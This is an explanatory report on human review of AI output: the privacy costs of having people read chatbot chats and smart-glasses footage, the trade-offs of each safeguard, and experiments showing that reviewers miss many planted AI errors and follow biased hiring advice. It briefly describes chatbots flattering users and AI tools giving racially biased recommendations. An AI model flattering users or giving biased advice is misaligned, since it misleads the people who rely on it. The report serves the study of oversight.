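Owners of Meta's glasses sued the company in a federal court in California in March over advertising that promised a product "designed for privacy, controlled by you". *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the plaintiffs widened the case on 31 August to include people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. The plaintiffs also argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let reviewers overseas inspect the recording. Meta disputes the allegations and compares its review practices to those of many other companies. The case was still in progress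 in early September, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

### The duty to tell people who receives their data

European law requires a company to tell people who will receive their personal data. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025, in a case about a failed bank, that this duty applies even when the recipient can't tell whose data it is.

The case began after the EU's Single Resolution Board took charge of Banco Popular Español in 2017, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The board had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors, and it invited their comments. It sent the comments to its contractor, Deloitte, in pseudonymised form, meaning Deloitte did not get the names but the board could still link each comment to its writer. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of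 pseudonymised data* explains that the board's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained, and the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the board had broken its duty to inform them.

A lower court annulled that decision because the supervisor had not examined whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view. The Court of Justice disagreed. According to eucrim's summary of the judgment, a person's opinions are personal data, and pseudonymised data can remain personal for the organisation that collected them even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. The duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data, so it doesn't depend on whether the recipient can later identify them.

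Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily. When OpenAI collects a conversation, it knows which account the conversation comes from, so it must inform the user even if it later removes the username. This seems right. The ruling concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but PayTechLaw's *Milestone in Data Protection* argues that it also applies to the GDPR because the two laws are similar.

The ruling doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law. Heuking (2025) notes that an organisation must name the recipients "and/or categories of recipients", so OpenAI may not have to name each contracting firm. It can argue that "trusted service providers" is such a category, but a regulator would still have to decide whether that phrase on a help page makes it clear enough to users that a stranger may read their chats.

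Heuking also points out that data can count as anonymous for a recipient who has no means of identifying anyone, in which case the GDPR doesn't apply to that recipient. A contracting firm might argue this for a well-redacted chat, but the argument would be harder to make for a chat with a memory summary that gives the user's job, hobbies and likely location.

### What chatbot companies disclose

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies, help pages and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies trained on consumer chats by default and reserved the right to have people read conversations. Only Google warned users prominently in the chatbot itself, telling them not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The study covers what companies tell the public, so it can't show how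 many chats their reviewers read or whether the companies keep their promises.

Anthropic told 404 Media that it uses human review for users who turn on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. This suggests that users must opt in, but Christakis counts Anthropic among the companies that train by default and dates the change to September 2025.

The companies also make users give up some convenience for privacy. When Gemini users turn off "Keep Activity" to limit the use of their data, Google generally stops saving their chats too, so they can't easily return to a draft or an unfinished question. Another company stores conversations for five years instead of 30 days if users agree to training, although users can delete a conversation sooner.

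Christakis found that reviewed chats can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. One company can keep chats for up to two years if its safety system flags them, and can keep that system's numerical scores for seven.

Many users know little about this practice. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, by Christakis, cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. In an American survey, 45% of adults thought that chatbot companies should never store health information. Christakis wants every chatbot to display a notice about human review, and companies to say which suppliers can read full chats. Where feasible, companies should also notify users when they send a conversation to a reviewer. These measures are inexpensive and would remove most of the surprise of learning that people review chats. But when a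 company warns users against sharing secrets, it leaves them to solve a problem that it creates by designing a chatbot people want to confide in.

### The reviewers' own position

Pay for this work varies widely. One Project Lily reviewer told 404 Media that the job was "very rote" and that the instructions kept changing and often clashed, but it reportedly paid more than $50 an hour. Between 2019 and 2023, Sama employed people in Nairobi to moderate Facebook posts for as little as $1.50 an hour. They spent hours each day looking at graphic violence and sexual abuse. The Next Web reports that 81% of 144 Sama moderators who underwent a clinical assessment, or at least 116 people, had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The share could be lower among all moderators, because people who seek an assessment may be more ill than their colleagues.

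Sama later said it regretted taking on that work and moved to labelling data, which people generally consider less harmful. But how distressing labelling is depends on the material, and nobody can predict what a camera on someone's face will record. The workers who labelled the glasses footage were often the only people who could notice a breach of privacy, but they had no way to flag a clip that seemed to show someone without their consent, and they risked their jobs if they refused to watch it.

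Secrecy agreements add to the difficulty. A company has to forbid reviewers to repeat what they read to protect users, but the same agreements discourage workers from revealing how the company treats users' data. The public learned about Project Lily, Meta's chatbot reviews and the glasses footage from leaked documents and workers who talked to journalists. A fairer agreement would protect the content of chats while allowing workers to report a company's practices to a regulator.

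The platforms that hire reviewers also collect a lot of data about them. On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, which owns Outlier, one of the platforms that supplied Meta's chat reviewers. The complaints concern workers in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to a ChatGPT-written analysis of the documents, published by Hetzscholdt (2026) in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, noyb accuses Outlier of unlawful tracking, intrusive identity checks and ignoring workers' requests for their own data. Scale AI had not commented when Reuters reported the filing, and regulators had yet to decide.

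The requests for data may be the easiest part to prove, because dated messages can show whether Outlier answered them. Workers had made the requests partly to find out whether automated decisions affected them. The evidence of tracking is less conclusive, because records of workers' internet traffic show that their browsers contacted outside tracking services, but not whether the workers had consented.

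Outlier's privacy policy lets the company collect workers' government identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, both at sign-up and later, and keep them for up to two years after the last contact. There is a reasonable case for some identity checks, because a company that gives private chats to people working from home should know who they are. The policy also permits the company to share workers' information with advertising networks, and the need to check identities doesn't explain that.

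A research report published with the complaints draws on 94 instruction manuals and about 35 interviews in 13 European countries. Workers described unpaid preparation, unpredictable access to tasks and psychological strain. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are.

### What each safeguard gives up

Companies could start by reading fewer chats. To estimate the share p of replies that flatter the user, with a 95% margin of error m, a company needs a random sample of about

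n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

If 10% of replies are flattering, a company needs to sample about 3,460 chats to estimate that share with a margin of error of one percentage point, whether it has a million conversations or a billion. If each reviewer reads 60 chats a day, 58 reviewers could read the sample in one day.

A sample of this size would probably miss rare faults. If one chat in 100,000 contains a dangerous reply, the sample has about a 3% chance of including one. A company that wants equally precise figures for each of 20 languages needs 20 such samples, or about 69,000 chats. Training a model on the ratings takes many more chats than measuring a fault does, which may be why OpenAI employs hundreds of reviewers.

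Companies that asked for consent would still have plenty of material to review. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so if only 5% agreed to human review, OpenAI could use chats from 45 million people. But those people would not be typical, because someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet is more likely to agree than someone who is hiding an illness from their family. Reviewers would therefore see fewer of the conversations in which a bad answer does the most harm. Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A user can agree to share their own medical history but not their sister's, and the owner of smart glasses can't agree on behalf of everyone they meet.

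Redaction removes some of the context. If the filter masks a date, reviewers can't tell whether the chatbot got it right. This matters little for Project Lily, where reviewers mostly judge tone, but a lot for a review of accuracy or personalisation. Video is harder to redact than text because the activity itself is often private. Blurring the face of someone on the toilet doesn't make the clip fit for a stranger to watch, so the software would have to discard it. Meta would then have less bathroom footage to train its AI on, which seems acceptable.

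A company can also have reviewers leave their phones outside and work in a secure room, on computers that cannot copy or send anything. This makes leaks and theft less likely, but it requires offices and supervisors and rules out the remote workers whom platforms such as Outlier recruit. It would not have prevented the intrusion itself, because Sama's workers would still have seen the same footage. Workers would also find it harder to show a journalist or regulator evidence of bad practice.

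Automated summaries go further, because a model reads the individual chats instead of people. It sorts them into groups and reports, for example, that flattery is most common in conversations about business ideas. To protect privacy, the system has to hide very small groups, since a summary of a group of one would describe a single person's chat, but this also hides rare faults. Reviewers would depend on the model to detect flattery, and they couldn't check its accuracy without opening some of the chats. One compromise is to let the model read everything and have people check a small random sample from users who have agreed to it.

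Christakis proposes a separate "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. The company would not train on these chats or use them for advertising, and would by default delete them quickly. It would keep any memories apart from the rest of the user's account. Staff could open a chat only in exceptional cases, under set criteria, and would leave a record that auditors could inspect. Some of the technology already exists in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on servers designed so that Apple cannot see the data, and in a similar system Meta has built for WhatsApp. Christakis adds that outsiders must be able to verify the protection, or the name would be little more than marketing.

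Flattery is most dangerous in these chats, and a company that closed them to reviewers would know less about them than about any others. If a chatbot began encouraging people to stop taking their medicine, no reviewer would come across it by chance. The company would have to rely on complaints, chats that patients volunteered and invented conversations like those the psychologists at Grow Therapy wrote. Invented conversations can test only for dangers that their writers think of.

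## Three experiments on whether reviewers catch AI mistakes

An organisation rarely knows how many AI mistakes its reviewers overlook, because missed mistakes leave no record. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in material they present as an AI's work. Three recent experiments did so with figures from company reports, a school grade and replies to patients. Reviewers caught 82% of the simplest errors, but only a quarter of reviewers corrected a draft reply that described a child's medical emergency as a stomach bug.

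### Checking figures from company reports

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared beside a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which participants had to accept or flag as wrong. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, scope 2 from the electricity it buys, and scope 3 from elsewhere in its supply chain. Rules at the bottom of the screen explained which figures counted; for example, a figure had to cover the whole company.

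The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in the same task. Some wrong suggestions gave a real figure for the wrong year or scope. Others had wrong digits or gave a figure that the rules excluded.

Everyone saw the same three tables first. All three suggestions were right for half of the participants and wrong for the other half, to test whether an early impression of the AI would last. Four of the remaining seven suggestions were wrong, and the results cover only these seven. The researchers also randomly varied whether people who flagged an error had to type the correct value, and whether the most accurate tenth would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 fee.

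People who had to type a correction flagged fewer suggestions than people who only had to flag. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object without making their judgement worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correcting takes effort, which is true, but it doesn't mention that they also raised fewer false alarms. Where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, an organisation could follow the researchers' suggestion and have one group flag errors and another correct them.

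Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or the task too hard for extra effort to help. More surprisingly, three wrong answers in a row didn't make people warier. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each suggestion on its own.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half flagged more suggestions, including more correct ones, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. Scepticism was especially useful here because more than half of the seven suggestions were wrong. If the AI were right 98% of the time, most of the figures these participants flagged would be correct.

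The kind of error mattered more than any of the conditions. Participants caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of the figures that the rules excluded. They could find the first two kinds by comparing numbers, but had to understand the rules to find the third. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion from BlackBerry's report that depended on the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

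Beck and colleagues published the experiment in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. Its main weakness is that every participant saw suggestions attributed to an AI. Without a group that read the tables unaided, we can't separate the errors people missed because they trusted the AI from those they missed because the tables were hard. The participants were also online workers who spent about nine minutes on the tables, so the experiment shows little about experts or fatigue.

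### Correcting a grade that is too harsh or too lenient

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece were less critical of the same mistake when it was attributed to AI rather than to a person. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with five answers marked right or wrong and a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had.

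In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so a fair grade would have been 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so a fair grade would have been 2. Teachers then gave the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off.

| Planted grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade |
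|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

In the harsh version, the two averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the groups, such as subject, experience and county, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points. This is 22% of the gap under the human label, the figure the press reported. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate is 0.10 to 0.50 points, or about 8% to 36%. In the lenient version, the difference between the labels was small enough to be due to chance.

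Teachers were therefore more willing to let a harsh grade stand when they thought it came from an AI. But the lenient version left a larger gap no matter who had supposedly given the grade, perhaps because many teachers dislike giving a student 2 out of 10.

The researchers think that when an AI is "being strict, people read that as competence," as Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities, and perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect in the harsh version. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying that choice. The paper also reports that teachers considered human graders more able than AI in both versions, but elsewhere it reports that the AI label was associated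 with higher perceived ability in the harsh one.

The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences from other teachers are uncertain because some of the confidence intervals overlap. But the result for teachers confident with technology fits the finding by Beck and colleagues that people who like AI miss more of its errors, so a school that asks its keenest AI users to supervise an AI grader may be choosing the wrong people.

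The exercise came with an answer key, so this error was unusually easy to find. Real grading is more ambiguous, and each teacher graded only one exercise.

### Doctors who edited AI-drafted replies

More than 100 American health systems use generative models to draft replies to patients, and doctors are supposed to check these drafts before sending them. Biro and colleagues tested this check in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 messages with AI drafts and could edit each draft before "sending" it.

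Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had the symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

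Reviewers can also edit a draft without catching its errors. At least 13 doctors missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four must have edited the text and left the error in.

This makes it hard to take comfort from hospitals' experience with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in pilot projects used few of the drafts and edited almost all of those they did use. These doctors may well be more careful than doctors in a simulation, where no patient can come to harm. But the pilots commonly measured how much text doctors changed, and a doctor can shorten a draft considerably and still miss a wrong dose. Most drafts need changes anyway. A Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages found that drafts were often too long and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, as Shryock reports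 in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*.

The simulation included only 20 doctors, so the rates are uncertain. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 41% to 85%. All the doctors worked with drafts, so the simulation can't show how many mistakes they would have made when writing alone.

### The measured catch rates

Doctors caught about 33% of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The emissions experiment has a published catch rate for each kind of error but no overall rate. If each of the four kinds appeared once among the seven tables, participants caught about 67% of the errors on average. Since their overall accuracy was also 67%, they would have wrongly flagged about a third of the correct figures. Most of those false alarms came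 from the BlackBerry table, and the rate on the other two correct figures would have been about 10%.

The teachers' results can't be converted in this way, because the published outcome is an average distance. A gap of 1.5 points could mean that half of the teachers changed nothing and half corrected the grade completely, or that everyone moved it halfway.

Two other experiments provide comparable figures. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms that came with suggestions they believed were from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants answered questions about tutoring with the help of AI labels, some of which were wrong.

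| Reviewers | Error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants, emissions | Wrong digits | 82% |
| Online participants, emissions | Figure from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Online participants, emissions | Figure excluded by the rules | 31% |
| Primary care doctors | Faulty reply to a patient | about 33% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong mammogram category | 46% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong mammogram category | 20% |
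| Tutors | Wrong label | 34% |
| Online participants, tutoring | Wrong label | about 25% |

The two highest rates are for errors that people could find by comparing the AI's figure with a table on the same screen. To catch the others, reviewers needed their own knowledge or judgment. The radiologists had the necessary skill, since they rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

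If reviewers caught 33% of errors, they would miss 134 of the 200 errors in the first section's example even after reading all 10,000 outputs. At that rate, finding no errors in a sample of 300 would rule out only error rates above about 3%.

Outside the laboratory, reviewers could catch a larger or smaller share of AI mistakes. Real doctors know their patients and answer for their own errors, which might help them catch more. But 22% of the drafts the doctors reviewed and more than half of the emissions figures were wrong. People find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare, so reviewers might catch a smaller share if the AI they use makes fewer mistakes.

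### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has made a judgment. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, an interruption designed to make people think before they accept a suggestion. Another version asks people to consider why the AI might be wrong. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in tasks with a single decision. But three of them failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that the most effective measures were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome.

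Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a stricter arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and the person never sees the AI's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers calculated how this would have worked in ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and false headlines. They found that it would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides.

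However, the independent arrangement was worse for catching AI mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the final decision was correct about 12 percentage points less often than with ordinary advice. The cases where the first person and the AI disagreed show why.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Right decision, AI as adviser | Right decision, second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
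| AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had reached their own answer usually kept it. This protected them from wrong advice but also made them reject right advice about two-thirds of the time. A second person had no earlier answer to defend and usually agreed with the AI when it was right. When the AI was wrong, the case was often difficult for people too, so the second person made the AI's mistake about half the time. Using a second person worked better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If the gains and losses per case stayed the same, it would work better with any AI that is right more than about 53% of the time.

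This approach takes more work, since a second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also needs answers a computer can compare, such as "cancer" or "not cancer". A doctor who had already written a complete reply to a patient would have no use for the AI's draft.

On longer tasks, it may help reviewers to work through part of the problem before seeing the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's top two answers did much better when the model was right but not meaningfully better when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear in another condition, where people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. A doctor could list the urgent diagnoses that fit a patient's symptoms before opening the AI's draft, which would take less time than writing a reply.

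### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation that points to the row and column of an emissions table meets this condition. A paragraph on why a child probably has a stomach virus doesn't, because the doctor still has to think of other diagnoses. Other research has found that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In the skin cancer data that Berger and colleagues used, expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with advice alone.

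Even so, *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), found that experiments in which the AI explains itself tend to show larger gains in average performance. Both findings can be true, because average performance can improve even as people accept more mistakes, as happened in Skitka's simulated flights.

General warnings are easy to add, and nearly every chatbot has one. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may stop noticing a warning they see every day, or take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Megalokonomou also doubts that telling people AI can be wrong is enough, and wants training to show them when their own judgment is likely to fail.

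There is better evidence for warnings about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

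The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error. If all three share the first model's mistake, the doctor will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than no light.

All 72 doctors had already been trained in AI, but an earlier trial suggests that doctors with such training are still vulnerable to AI mistakes. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations for six cases, and the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The second group scored 14 points lower after adjustment. If the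 errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower.

Every doctor in that trial had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done even worse. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* cites a more direct test, a preprint by Puppart and Aru. According to its title, a short AI-literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance. Neither result rules out that training could help if people practised on the errors their system makes. Goulas and colleagues are developing a programme for teachers.

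### Planted errors as a routine check

Beck and colleagues propose planting errors throughout a reviewer's work to see whether the reviewer notices them. They did not test this, and none of the experiments described here shows whether planting errors keeps people alert. It would at least let organisations estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches, which most don't know. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated share is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

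The result is useful only if the planted errors resemble real ones. An organisation that planted wrong digits in the emissions task would conclude that its reviewers catch about four errors in five, even though they would miss most of the figures that break a rule. The organisation would also have to remove every planted error that reviewers missed, because one left in a reply to a patient would be as dangerous as a real error.

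### When a reviewer makes the result worse

A reviewer can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose an AI makes errors at rate p, and the reviewer corrects a share c of them but spoils a share f of the correct outputs. The review reduces the number of errors only if

pc > (1 − p)f.

If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, review improves the results only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about 1.2% of the correct outputs. A reviewer who catches 67% of errors and spoils 10% of correct outputs would improve the results only if the AI is wrong more than 13% of the time. Those rates are roughly the estimate for the emissions task without the BlackBerry table. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a hospital may reasonably accept several needless changes to avoid one missed blood clot.

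The same problem appears across many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues have twice combined studies that compare people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. Their 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Their 2026 analysis covers 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents found and read. Both use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

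| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a value of +0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The confidence interval for this loss in 2026 runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so the loss is not clearly larger than in 2024.

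The benefit of combining people and AI depends heavily on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than either alone (+0.46) when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone (−0.54) when the AI was better. In one example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that losses were typical in decision tasks, while the combination tended to do better in creating content.

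Results vary widely between the experiments behind these averages, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a test of the AI alone. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the human-AI combination. Researchers learn whether the human or the AI was better only after the experiment, and choosing the higher of the two measured scores favours whichever was raised by chance.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model. Those doctors had a median score of 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors with access could have scored much higher by following the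 model's advice more often, so trusting a model too little can be as harmful as trusting it too much.

People working with AI can still outperform both people alone and AI alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant doesn't respond. The AI was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement, but reviewers using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone on most of them. These reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. They checked one requirement at a time, which may have made the mistakes easier to find than in a whole diagnosis or a page of text.

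The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but a study of radiologists supports it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI. This would probably raise average accuracy, but no radiologist would check the cases assigned to the AI, so a hospital would need another way to find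 the AI's errors.

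## Reviewing biased hiring recommendations

Racial bias in an AI's hiring recommendations is harder to find than a wrong dose in a medical draft, which a doctor can catch by reading carefully, because each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AIES conference on AI ethics, reports an experiment in which 528 people in the United States shortlisted job candidates with and without AI advice. When the advice favoured one race, most of the shortlists did too.

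The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

### Choosing among equally qualified candidates

Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five men's résumés and choose three of the men to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified. ChatGPT had written their work histories, and the researchers used those that a separate panel had rated most alike. The candidates' names and their memberships in student and cultural organisations indicated their race. Including a fifth, unqualified candidate helped to disguise the study's purpose and identify participants who were not paying attention.

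The 16 occupations included eight that paid about $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight that paid about $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper and usher.

The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. To set a realistic moderate level, they had three language models rank résumés and copied the rate at which the models preferred white men. They also reversed this bias for some participants. In the severe version, the AI recommended both white candidates and neither of the others, or the reverse. Each participant completed one scenario without AI, then three more in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice.

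Since participants chose three of the four qualified men, every valid shortlist had two men from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share with two white men.

| AI's advice | Advice favouring white men | Shortlists favouring white men, high-paid jobs | Shortlists favouring white men, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
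| Moderate bias towards white men | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white men | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Only white men | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| No white men | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from its choices. When the bias was severe, they resisted it slightly but still followed it 85% to 91% of the time.

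These figures determine each candidate's chance of an interview. If a share p of shortlists has two white men, a white candidate's chance is (1 + p)/2 and a non-white candidate's is (2 − p)/2. Without AI, both had about a 75% chance in high-paid jobs. When the AI was moderately biased towards white men, a white candidate's chance was 87.5% and a non-white candidate's was 62.5%.

Participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate, because the qualified candidates were equally good and the AI in effect broke a tie. People might resist a biased recommendation more often if following it meant rejecting a clearly better candidate. The participants were also online workers, although those with hiring experience did no better. Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,526 scenarios, after discarding those in which participants chose the unqualified candidate and 429 in which the AI had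 made recommendations in the wrong proportions.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably show how much it influenced them. Those who called its advice unimportant changed their choices by 4 percentage points when the AI was severely biased in line with a common stereotype, recommending white men for high-paid jobs and other men for low-paid ones. When the bias was reversed, they changed their choices by 49 points. Kyra Wilson told the university, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

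Professionals may be less likely than other people to follow biased hiring recommendations. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions and largely ignored the AI's advice. But *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), also from EU Policy Lab, reports that they were just as likely to follow a system designed to be fair as one that was not.

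### Taking an implicit association test first

Some of the Washington participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when race and social status share the same keys. Faster sorting with one pairing suggests that a person associates that race and status more strongly. Many employers use such tests in bias training.

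People who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. For high-paid jobs, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher, and for low-paid jobs, their preference for Asian candidates was about 13% lower. The overall effect of test order differed significantly between high-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the 13% differences are only trends. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices. An employer could reasonably try the test, but shouldn't rely on it to protect applicants from a biased tool.

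### A bias that no single decision shows

Suppose an employer receives applications from two groups of 100 equally qualified people, and interviews 30 from group A and 20 from group B. Group B's selection rate divided by group A's is 20%/30%, or 0.67. Under a US guideline called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages one group, whether or not the employer intended it. With 30 interviews for group A, group B would need 24 to reach 0.8.

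A reviewer who reread all 80 rejections in group B would find nothing to correct. Everyone in group B was qualified, but so were the 70 people rejected from group A, and there were only 50 interviews. With equal treatment, each group would have had about 25 interviews, but nobody can say which five people in group B missed out. A reviewer's catch rate doesn't reveal this bias, because it only measures how many faulty outputs the reviewer catches, and none of these decisions is faulty by itself.

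Reviewers could notice the pattern if they kept count, but they would need many cases. In the Washington task, a fair reviewer would favour white men in half of the shortlists, and would do so in four consecutive shortlists about 6% of the time by chance. Over 20 shortlists, a fair reviewer would favour white men in 15 or more only about 2% of the time. If an employer divides the work among many managers, each may see too few shortlists to notice the pattern.

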